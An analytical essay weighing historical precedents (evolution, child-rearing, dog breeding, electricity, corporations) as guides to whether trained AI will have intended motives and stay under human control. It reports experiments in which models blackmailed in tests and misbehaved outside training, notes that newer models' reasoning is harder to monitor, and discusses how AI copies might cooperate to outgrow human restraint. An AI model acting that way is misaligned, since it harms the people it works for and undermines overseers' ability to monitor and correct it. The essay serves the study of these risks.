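| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

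In the last row's examples, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the tests the AI has to act. The training still carried over, and it worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of bad behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

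Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close copies of the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through further training by reward.

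In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This directly tests whether one model is a good precedent for another, although 4.7 times is a modest increase compared with the growth people worry about. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

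However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results on advice, where Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training carried over badly. But it suggests that developers cannot yet rely on the kind that carried over better.

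These experiments also don't involve a model that could overpower humanity. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will perform as models become more capable.

Lindsey also describes a change that makes older models a less reliable guide to newer ones. Researchers have often caught problems with a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers who caught a problem in an older model by reading its reasoning may therefore miss the same problem in a newer one if they rely on that method. For this reason, Lindsey's team is working on tools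 for inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

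## "AI is trained, not evolved", applied to both sides

Experiments can show how a model behaves after a certain kind of training, but people who argue about what much stronger systems would try to do still turn to living things for comparison. Some say that evolution shows how far a mind's motives can stray from whatever shaped it. Others reply that children and dogs mostly turn out as the people who raised or bred them wanted. Each side tells the other that AI is trained, not evolved. The question for the test is whether a trained AI will have the motives its developers intended.

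Four precedents cover most of the argument. Genetic fitness here means, roughly, success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives.

| Precedent | Usual lesson for AI | Did gradient descent produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection produced people who don't pursue genetic fitness | A trained AI will want something other than its training target | No |
| People came to value honesty and friendship | A capable AI may come to value them too | No |
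| Children learn the values of those around them | An AI will absorb the values in its training data | No |
| Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs | Developers can select for friendliness and get it | No |

The objection "gradient descent didn't produce it" rules out every row if that difference alone is enough to reject a comparison. Someone who uses it to dismiss the comparison to evolution must also give up the comparisons to children and dogs, and someone who uses it to dismiss the comparison to human friendship can no longer cite contraception.

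An objector might try to rescue the children by arguing that brains learn by something close to gradient descent. Neuroscientists haven't settled whether they do. But natural selection comes close to it too, at least in an idealised form. Take a network with parameters θ and error L, add a small random amount to every parameter, and keep the change only if the error falls. If the random amounts follow a bell curve with a small spread σ, the average result of one trial is

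average change in θ = −(σ / √(2π)) × ∇L / |∇L|

Changes that don't affect the error are as likely to go one way as the other, so they cancel out. The remaining change points in the same direction as a step of gradient descent, but progress is far slower. If each of n parameters changes randomly by about σ, the total change has a size of about σ√n. For a model with 405 billion parameters, √n is about 640,000, so almost all of each change is wasted. Real evolution is messier, with sex, populations and changing surroundings. Still, if a rough resemblance to gradient descent is enough for human learning to count as training, it is enough for natural selection too.

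### What each process can change

A narrower version of the objection is that gradient descent works on the network itself, while natural selection works on a genome, which then has to direct the growth of a whole brain.

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each one of four letters, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same figure and adds that a lot of the genome is repetitive junk. If a brain has 100 trillion connections, a common estimate, the genome has one bit for every 17,000 of them. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

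The narrower rule is that if a process could shape a mind only through a small genome, we can learn nothing from it about the motives gradient descent will produce.

| Precedent | Did it work only through the genome? | Result | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who don't pursue genetic fitness | Yes | Excluded | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Human honesty and friendship | Largely, though culture helped | Mostly excluded | People who expect AI to become kind |
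| Children's learning | No, but genes set many of the rewards | Partly kept | Barnett and colleagues |
| Dog breeding | Almost entirely | Excluded | A proposal from early 2026 |

Both sides argue that AI is trained, not evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference to deny that AI will acquire human friendliness, but they still use evolution as their main example of how you don't get what you train for. Barnett and colleagues use the same difference to reject the evolution analogy, and compare AI training to human learning instead.

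### Friendship as a shortcut

Our ancestors did better if others in their group thought they were good friends. A person could seem like a good friend by keeping track of who was watching and what they could get away with, but the genetic instructions for that would be very long. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that genes that make someone a genuine friend are a much simpler solution. They explain honesty similarly. People had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe, and no genome could hold a complete guide to lying, so some of us came to care about honesty itself.

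A network has room for huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it could learn to sound friendly in one situation after another without any general concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even if developers trained an AI in the exact surroundings of early humans, we shouldn't expect it to turn out like us. Most animals didn't turn out like us either. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

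Another supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, suggests a similar origin for empathy. Early humans could predict what someone else would do by using their own brains as a model, because the brains worked alike. We feel some of what we imitate, which may be why we wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start with a brain like ours, so it has to learn about pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to building a robot arm. Human arms are soft and full of blood for good reasons, but engineers can build an arm that works well without being either.

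These are causal differences, although Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the history behind them is partly guesswork. The argument about friendship also depends on how strongly gradient descent favours simple solutions. If it favours them strongly, training might produce a general concern for people because that is simpler than thousands of separate habits. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis (2024), an optimist makes this case, citing the theory that networks cope with unfamiliar inputs because they are biased towards simple functions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias of this kind, but think it is much weaker than in natural selection.

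They picture a 2024 language model as a vast store of fairly shallow patterns, though they call this a wild guess. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four steps in each, so it can carry out only about 500 steps in a row before producing the next piece of text. Longer reasoning has to pass through the text it writes. By August 2025 they thought newer models seemed less shallow. As models rely less on stored patterns, there is less reason to think that their friendliness is only a collection of patterns. However, a model that reasons well could also work out when being friendly is to its advantage.

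### Whether the same reason rules out contraception

The small genome also seems to explain why people don't pursue genetic fitness. The concept is recent, and a genome has no obvious way to encode it. It could encode a liking for sex and sweet food, which usually went along with having surviving offspring. On this account, our appetites are shortcuts for the same reason that friendship is. If lack of space in the genome makes human friendship a poor guide to AI, it makes contraception a poor guide too. A language model, by contrast, can already define genetic fitness well, or describe what its developers want from it.

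The most modest defence is to treat evolution as a counterexample. One species, however it came about, is enough to refute the assumption some people may make that selecting hard enough for a result always produces a mind that wants that result. Steven Byrnes is happy to use evolution this way in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, despite his doubts about the comparison.

A counterexample shows only that something can happen. Barnett and colleagues quote the book as calling an AI's mature preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". If evolution is only a counterexample, it can't support so strong a claim, and the claim needs another argument.

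Yudkowsky and Soares do have an argument that doesn't mention evolution. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes it from their book's online resources. Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, but it might instead like smooth movements of its arm, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these motives would have led it to paint the barn, so training that checks only the barn's colour can't distinguish between them, however finely it adjusts the parameters.

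Someone who relies on this argument could drop evolution and lose very little, as the formula for weighing precedents by degrees shows. Let the estimate be the chance that an AI's motives will differ from the intended ones, and count evolution as a case where they certainly did. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cause at work in evolution also operates in AI. Evolution then moves a person who began at 90% to 91%, and a person who began at 10% to 19%. They still disagree almost as much as they did before considering evolution.

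The argument about the barn may prove too much as well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say this of anyone. A colleague who brings in cookies may be generous or may be plotting to poison everyone, but we don't take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence.

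Yudkowsky and Soares can answer with their account of empathy. We judge colleagues fairly well because their brains work like ours, which isn't true of an AI. Companies also train chatbots to sound friendly, whereas nobody adjusted the colleague's brain to make them bring cookies. These differences justify less trust in a chatbot's good nature than in a colleague's, but they don't show that the chatbot is probably hostile.

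A more ambitious defence is that the small genome was only part of the reason human motives departed from fitness. A liking for sweet food helped our ancestors when it led them to fruit, but became a problem once people could make ice cream. A network could go wrong in new surroundings in the same way, even if training had adjusted every parameter.

Harms makes this argument in reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had listed five differences between evolution and training by reward. One was that AI has no counterpart to liking sex. Harms suggests several, including politeness, ending a reply with a question, and getting people to press the "like" button. All of them accompany good results in training but would make bad ultimate aims. Bentham's Bulldog also objected that evolution had selected for fitness itself, not for organisms that cared about fitness. Harms answers that rewards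 work the same way, because they depend on what a model does, not on what it believes.

Harms accepts that it matters that AI has intelligent designers. Developers can foresee some new circumstances and train for them, while nothing in our ancestors' history prepared humans for condoms. But he doubts that developers will foresee enough. He imagines a human mind, running as software, that alters itself until it wants only to work as an accountant and accumulate money. Almost nothing in a language model's training would prepare it for such a being.

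The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues partly support him, since a model that had learned to pass the blackmail test still misbehaved in situations far from its training. Adjusting every parameter doesn't solve that problem by itself. Other methods generalized much better, though, and studying evolution wouldn't help us predict which ones.

The rule about genomes is therefore too broad. It is a reason not to use evolution to judge how closely training can fit a target, but we can still learn from evolution what might go wrong when circumstances change.

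Yudkowsky and Soares also have to avoid stating their lesson too broadly. In the Overcoming Bias post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, published the day their book came out, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrased their argument as the claim that we can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that it came from natural selection or from training on data. Children also learn from what they see and hear, and later live in a changed world, so by this rule parents could predict very little about their grown-up children. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that parents can rely on their children having human brains.

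### Children, rewards and moneylending

Barnett and colleagues think the lesson from evolution confuses two kinds of training. The genome contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, so natural selection could influence motives only indirectly. They compare this to training an algorithm that then trains a network. The network may well develop quirks that nobody could predict from the outer algorithm's goal. But we can infer little from this about how well we could predict a network that developers trained directly, if we knew the goal and data they used.

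They consider human learning a closer precedent because it changes the connections in the brain itself. They give the example of a person who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, and who will very likely come to think so too.

The ice cream example also seems less alarming when we treat it as a case of learning. Nobody is born wanting ice cream. People eat some, enjoy it and want more, so they learn to want something that rewarded them.

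The rule about genomes exempts human learning only in part. Genes strongly influence what a brain finds rewarding, such as sugar, warmth or other people's approval. A child who cared nothing for approval might learn that everyone condemns moneylending and not mind. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about culture. They say Christian belief in the equality of souls played an important part in ending slavery, but argue that such ideas had their effects because they acted on human brains. They think a different species would have reacted differently to the same history, so they don't expect raising an AI like a child to make it good.

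Barnett and colleagues could reply that developers are in a better position than parents. Genes may make it rewarding for a child to bully or cheat, whereas developers choose what to reward in a model and can train it on billions of examples. But the comparison depends on both processes adjusting connections directly in response to experience, which they do whoever sets the rewards.

This is a fair defence as long as developers choose good rewards. Many companies have trained chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Harms points out that if slaveholders had done the rating, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. Such an AI would support Barnett and colleagues' claim that you get what you train for, but it would be no safer.

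The moneylending example is also easy, because the child hears the rule constantly and goes on living among people who believe it. It is weaker evidence of what the child would do with far more power than its teachers, or in a situation they had never considered. Medieval Christians widely accepted that usury was a sin, yet merchants devised contracts that paid a return under another name.

A story by Byrnes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* starts from human learning and still ends in surprises. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, and rewards for things like eating sugar and avoiding injury. She tests the design on groups of people in Africa, finds that it works, and leaves. When she comes back in 2025, hardly anyone would spend their life savings on a chance to pass on their genes as a sperm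 donor. People care about tattoos and the position of Jupiter, take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and explore video games instead of the countryside.

Ev stands for AI developers, and learning within a lifetime stands for AI training. Byrnes thinks that people surprised Ev mainly because they could invent things that didn't exist during her tests, and he expects an AI that can develop new technology by itself to surprise its developers for the same reason. Some people reply that Ev ought to be fairly pleased, since humans haven't died out and most still want children. Byrnes answers that she is fictional and might have wanted many different things, but that she would have been surprised whatever she wanted.

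He takes more seriously the objection that Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems and correct them. Ev also shaped people only through a limited set of built-in rewards, whereas developers can train a model on detailed examples of what to do. In this respect she was a lot like natural selection, so the objection about genomes weakens her story too.

How much we can learn from upbringing depends partly on an older dispute about human nature. Answering CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes wrote that evolution had mostly designed a system for learning within a lifetime. He contrasted this with the view of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give such learning a smaller role, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to that view. If genes specify our motives in some detail, Barnett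 and colleagues are crediting upbringing with effects of natural selection.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares gradient descent to human evolution, and human learning to what a model picks up from the text in front of it. Two of his reasons are that developers usually train a network before anyone uses it, while people learn as they go, and that pre-training uses a whole internet's worth of text. Anyone using these differences in an argument about motives would have to explain why a separate training phase or a large amount of text should make motives harder to control.

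A more worrying difference found in experiments is that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, and further training can reverse the change. People's characters don't usually change this much after a few new rewards, so human learning would have been a poor guide to these results.

### Dog breeding as a better precedent

In early 2026 one writer proposed selective breeding as a better precedent than natural selection. Breeders decide where their animals live and which of them reproduce, much as developers choose a model's data and rewards. The writer would also judge dogs by whether they behave well around people, which is what breeders wanted, and not by whether they pursue genetic fitness. By this standard, breeding went rather well. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, less of the stress hormone cortisol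 and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that we describe a farmer as breeding cows for milk, not for fitness, even though the cows that give more milk leave more calves. Described in the same way, natural selection selected people for mating, finding food, making allies and avoiding disease, which most people still want to do. So part of the gap between human motives and the "target" comes from describing the target abstractly, as fitness.

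The pessimist in the dialogue replies with two cases of selective breeding that went wrong. When breeders selected insect groups for low numbers, they got insects that ate larvae rather than insects that bred less. When they selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. The optimist thinks a careful breeder could have predicted both results, though that is easier to say afterwards.

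Breeders can also miss traits they aren't checking. Bulldogs and pugs have the faces people wanted, but they also have trouble breathing. Natural selection made tigers bright orange, which works because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Critics of the breeding comparison fear that AI training will leave similar traits where developers don't look, and they point out that breeders at least start with a familiar animal.

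Breeding works through the genome, so the narrower rule excludes dogs as well as natural selection. The proposal's author accepts this difference but argues that it favours AI. Breeders must wait for useful variations to appear, and they can't write the idea of an ideal companion into a dog's genes. Gradient descent makes targeted changes to a network's parameters, and language models already have such concepts. On this argument, if breeding produced friendly dogs, gradient descent should do even better with AI because it is more precise.

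That follows only if finer control is an advantage in every respect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, friendship became genuine because the genome was too crude to produce anything more calculating. Finer control fits a model more closely to what training measures, which is mostly behaviour. Barnett and colleagues stress this closer fit, while Yudkowsky and Soares stress the weaker pressure towards simple, general motives. Both effects could be real, and neither side has shown which is larger.

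Dog breeders also started with an advantage, because wolves already lived in groups and bonded with each other, and breeders can work only with traits that a species already has. A network starts with random parameters. Training on human writing gives it a concept of friendliness before developers begin to reward friendly behaviour, but having the concept need not make it friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and the person who made the breeding proposal also accepts that a model can understand what its developers want without wanting it too.

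The proposal doesn't rely on dogs alone. Its author thinks human learning and breeding each share one useful feature with AI training.

| Process | Does it change the mind's connections directly? | Do people choose what it rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No |
| Human learning | Yes | Only partly |
| Dog breeding | No | Yes |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes |

The author infers that developers may do better than parents or breeders because they have both advantages. This is a reasonable hope, but none of the animal precedents combines the two, so we can't learn from them how the advantages work together. The combination could also do harm. If developers reward flattery by mistake, a process that adjusts the whole network may make flattery pervasive in the model's behavior.

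The author also admits that a friendly dog might not stay safe if it became superintelligent. It might replace us with owners who loved it and played with it more than any human could. Breeders could try to prevent this by selecting for better aims as the dogs became more intelligent. One defender of the comparison thinks that people bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly even as their abilities grew far beyond those of present humans, provided that the smartest of the friendly ones carefully ran the breeding programme at every stage. Nobody has tried anything like this, and dogs are all much less intelligent than their breeders.

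## "Past technologies were not agents", applied to both sides

People who expect AI to spread slowly and stay under human control usually cite electricity or the internet, not animals such as dogs, which have aims of their own. The common reply is that electricity and the internet were tools, whereas AI acts for itself.

### Electricity, and the reply that AI acts for itself

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most influential recent case for comparing AI to past technologies. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only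 when they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on history in their case about safety. Steamboat owners, meatpackers, mining companies and early aircraft makers all competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore much of the cost. They say this stopped once regulators made the companies bear that cost.

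The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, answered in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that past technologies are a poor guide to it. The blogger oliviahelens went further in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), arguing that earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world with their minds, while AI is the first that "can act on the world with its mind".

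The factual part of this reply is correct. AI systems now work as agents, and programmers routinely hand them whole tasks. According to oliviahelens, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. Narayanan and Kapoor study such systems. In May 2026, Google promoted its agents by claiming they had built an operating system for $916. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether this was true and called for independent evaluation. The list of essays on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 subtitled "Coding agents as normal technology". When Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as "an agent in determining its future", they mean that people and institutions will decide what becomes of the technology. They can believe that and still accept that a program chooses its own next step.

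Whether an AI system is an agent also depends on what its owners do with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that autonomy comes from the whole arrangement around a model, including its tools and permissions, so a company can sell the same model with or without autonomy. An agent also doesn't need feelings. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal entity called an "A-corp" for AI agents, says that an AI "wants" something only in the sense that describing it this way helps predict its behaviour.

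### What the difference removes

Suppose the question is whether people will be able to keep AI under control. The objector's rule is that we can learn nothing about controlling AI from how people controlled things that were not agents.

| Precedent | Usual lesson for AI | Was it an agent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Society adapts to a powerful technology and makes it safe | No | Excluded |
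| Cars and aircraft | Regulation can make a dangerous product safe | No, apart from some automated controls | Mostly excluded |
| Nuclear weapons | A technology can threaten everyone, so governments must restrict it | No | Excluded |
| Companies | People can live with powerful bodies that pursue their own goals | Yes | Kept |
| Employees | People can delegate to others whose motives they can't see | Yes | Kept |
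| Domesticated animals | People can control creatures stronger than they are | Yes | Kept |

The objection that past technologies were not agents rules out analogies between AI and tools but still allows analogies between AI and other agents, so it is not a fully general counterargument. Someone can consistently reject a comparison to electricity and then compare AI to companies or employees.

Many people who worry about AI cite nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn mention Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Bill Gates among those who have compared AI to nuclear technology. A warhead doesn't choose its target or try to stop anyone from dismantling it. If we can't learn about controlling AI from electricity because it was never an agent, we can't learn about it from nuclear weapons either.

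The objector can answer this by using the nuclear and electricity precedents for different questions. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that few states could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and that few organisations have enough computing power to build advanced AI models, with the United States and China controlling more than two-thirds of the world's supply. Whether the finished product is an agent makes no difference to whether governments can restrict who builds it. So the objector may keep the nuclear precedent for that question while rejecting electricity as a guide to control. By the same reasoning, Narayanan and Kapoor may keep electricity as a precedent for any question on which agency doesn't matter.

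Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power, not nuclear weapons, is the right precedent for accidents with civilian AI, though they leave military AI out of their analysis. Countries raced to build bombs but not power stations. An accident at a power station mostly harms the country that built it, and fear of accidents turned the public in many countries against nuclear power. Neither bombs nor reactors are agents, so agency can't explain why their histories differed.

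*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) raises much the same objection as Horowitz and Kahn, that AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium. The objection passes the test because the paper's own precedents, such as computer worms and encryption software, have no such bottleneck either. The US government tried to restrict encryption with export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, but court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back. The Bulletin's point about computing power does count against the paper's argument. The paper answers that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a shortage of chips causes little delay.

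The word "agent" also has unclear edges. An autopilot compares an aircraft's course with the intended one, corrects it and checks again, which fits a loose definition of agency. In 2010 automated trading programs apparently contributed to the "Flash Crash", a sudden collapse in share prices, and regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. So some past technologies acted by themselves, and people did control them. An objector could fairly reply that no trading program tried to find a way around the halt. But that changes the objection from whether a system is an agent to whether it can work against the people controlling it, which many agents can't do.

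### How fast firms adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor make separate arguments about the economy and about safety. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say the two overlap so little that someone could accept one and reject the other. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agreed with them about jobs and growth but disagreed about the dangers.

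The reasons given for slow adoption have little to do with whether AI is an agent. Somebody has to turn a model into a product, much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and laws and working habits change slowly. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) presents AI as able to prepare, carry out and check economic activity itself, but still holds that firms must reorganise before the gains appear.

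The AI Futures Project nevertheless identified a way that AI's likeness to people might speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a hospital program for detecting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases, as an example of why medicine adopts AI cautiously. The AI Futures Project replied that 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Hospitals hadn't needed to install anything. A doctor can ask a chatbot to look over a treatment plan, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. Electricity's benefits came slowly because owners had to rebuild their factories, whereas an office can take on one more assistant without being rebuilt. This is a causal difference, at least for small-scale use, but a firm that took on the equivalent of ten thousand assistants would probably have to reorganise.

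Agents can also be slower to spread than tools. Self-driving cars choose their own actions, and they took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. A car can't learn that way on public roads, because its mistakes might kill someone. The AI Futures Project objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some do passably after 10 or 20 hours. It attributes the delay to how much data the software needed, and expects better AI to need less. That may be right, but developers still have to convince regulators that the car is safe, and people tolerate less risk from software than from teenagers.

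Agency does affect how we measure adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024, when 40% of American adults had used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated rise in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%. Those figures fit a simple formula:

rise in productivity = share of hours spent using AI × gain per hour of use

The gain per hour of use is 25% at both ends of the range. Measuring by hours of use works for a tool, which does nothing unless someone is using it. But a programmer may spend five minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all night. As people hand over more work, the hours they spend using AI could fall, so judging the spread of agents by hours of use would underestimate it.

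### Whether people can keep control of it

Agency matters much more here. A motor can't anticipate being switched off. If electricity stayed under control partly because it had no aims that could conflict with ours, its history is a poor guide to systems that have such aims.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control doesn't depend much on this precedent. They recommend measures such as audits, continuous monitoring, and "least privilege", the rule in computer security that everyone gets only the access their task requires. Security specialists designed that rule largely with dishonest or careless people in mind, and people are agents. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to try out an AI on less important work before trusting it with more, as they do with new staff.

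Their argument depends far more on the claim that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI. They accept that computers beat us at chess, but attribute this mostly to speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. oliviahelens replies that Garry Kasparov, after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013 the person was contributing nothing. oliviahelens also mentions protein structure prediction, where people had levelled off at around 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. If many tasks turn out like these, a human supervisor may be unable to tell whether an agent's work is good.

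Some of this can be tested directly. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. By May 2026, according to figures that oliviahelens cites from the Forecasting Research Institute, language models had passed the typical member of the public and were on course to match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The models would refute the prediction if they did much better than those forecasters, but not if they only matched them.

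The slow spread of electricity would be no reason to worry less about people using AI for attacks, even if AI were only ever a tool. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers does not have to redesign a workplace first, as factory owners did to benefit from electricity.

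### Companies as the surviving precedent

If only agents count, companies are among the strongest precedents left. They pursue goals, they can do things no individual can, and their goals are not quite ours. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, used them to argue that the standard case for an AI catastrophe proves too much. She summarised that case roughly as follows:

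1. People will probably build very capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be disastrous for us, because good goals are hard to specify and hard to instil.
3. Such systems could take control of the future, either quickly or by steadily gathering power and resources.

She then replaced "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals too. One that pursued only revenue might serve its customers well for years, then use its influence in ways that plainly harmed society. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals, and it has far more resources than any one person. Companies cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity.

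Grace foresaw the obvious answers, such as that companies consist of people, who can restrain them, or that companies aren't clever or coherent enough. She replied, reasonably, that the argument about AI should then mention these differences, narrowing its rule so that it applies to AI and not to companies.

The best reply accepts the request and names a limit on how companies grow. A company gets most of its abilities from its staff. Walmart employs around two million people, about one in every 4,000 alive. They have to be paid and persuaded, and they don't all share its goals. Some leave, and some report wrongdoing. An AI system could run as many copies of itself as the available computers allowed, and the copies might cooperate far better than colleagues do. The narrowed argument is that a powerful agent with bad goals is catastrophic if it can outgrow everyone who might restrain it. This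 no longer implies that companies are catastrophic, but its proponents must also defend the premise that an AI system could grow that much.

Grace gave several reasons to doubt the premise. People owe most of their power to what their society has accumulated, so a genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive, working on it. She also expected the income from an AI's work to go to its owners, which would make it harder for the AI to build up power than for an employee, who can save up and start a rival firm. These are good reasons to doubt that one system slightly cleverer than a person could take over, but, as Grace acknowledged, they are weaker when applied to a very large number of systems working together.

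Another reply is that we should look at states rather than companies. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* observes that states are the most powerful human organisations. They have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have brought disaster on millions of people. In the comments, the writer imagines a second Earth where nobody has ever formed a group larger than a family, and whose people ask us whether large organisations are safe. It would be a mistake to tell them only about companies.

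Governments may also be why companies look so harmless. No state would let a company keep nuclear weapons, though some companies might well want them. The East India Company once had a large army and ruled much of India, until the British government took over in 1858. If companies behave because something stronger restrains them, their record suggests that AI would be manageable only as long as something stronger restrained it too.

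The other agents in the grid raise the same problem, because each has been kept in check by something that a very capable AI might not share.

| Precedent | What has kept it in check | Would this work on a very capable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Dependence on staff, and stronger governments | Governments might, for as long as they stayed stronger |
| Governments | Rival states, and dependence on soldiers and taxpayers | Rival AI systems might, unless they cooperated with each other |
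| Employees | Wages, the law, and managers who understand the work | Only where people could still judge the work |
| Domesticated animals | Owners who are cleverer, and selective breeding | Training might do what breeding did, but the owners would not be cleverer |

A horse is much stronger than its rider, but people manage horses mainly by understanding them better than horses understand people. Grace would add that cleverness alone doesn't give anyone control. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, doesn't have much power in the world.

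Employees are the most useful of these precedents for the near future, while people can still check most of what an agent does. Grace thought AI systems would be at a disadvantage as employees because nobody could be sure of their values, so managers would prefer people or simpler tools where trust mattered. An unpaid worker like the one in her argument has less reason to behave than a person does, because it has no wages or career to lose if it is caught cheating.

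### Arguing from continuity

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics can also apply the test to them. People have often predicted that some invention would change everything at once, and they have usually been wrong. oliviahelens warns that reasoning from this record, "taken to its limit", would mean that no change could ever be bigger than all the earlier ones. The Roman poet Lucretius made a similar point about a man who thinks a small river is mighty because he has never seen a larger one. As a strict rule, this reasoning proves too much, because in 1700 it would have excluded the Industrial Revolution, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a precedent.

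As a rule of thumb it does better. Suppose there have been n comparable technologies, and that the next one is as likely as any of them to be the biggest. The chance that it exceeds all the others is then

1 / (n + 1)

With 19 earlier technologies, the chance that the next one breaks the record is 5%. The chance that at least one of the next five does is 5/24, or about 21%. So a long history of smaller changes is a reason to doubt that any particular invention will be the largest yet, but a poor reason to think that none ever will. The formula also assumes that technologies are not becoming more powerful over time, and the chances are higher if they are.

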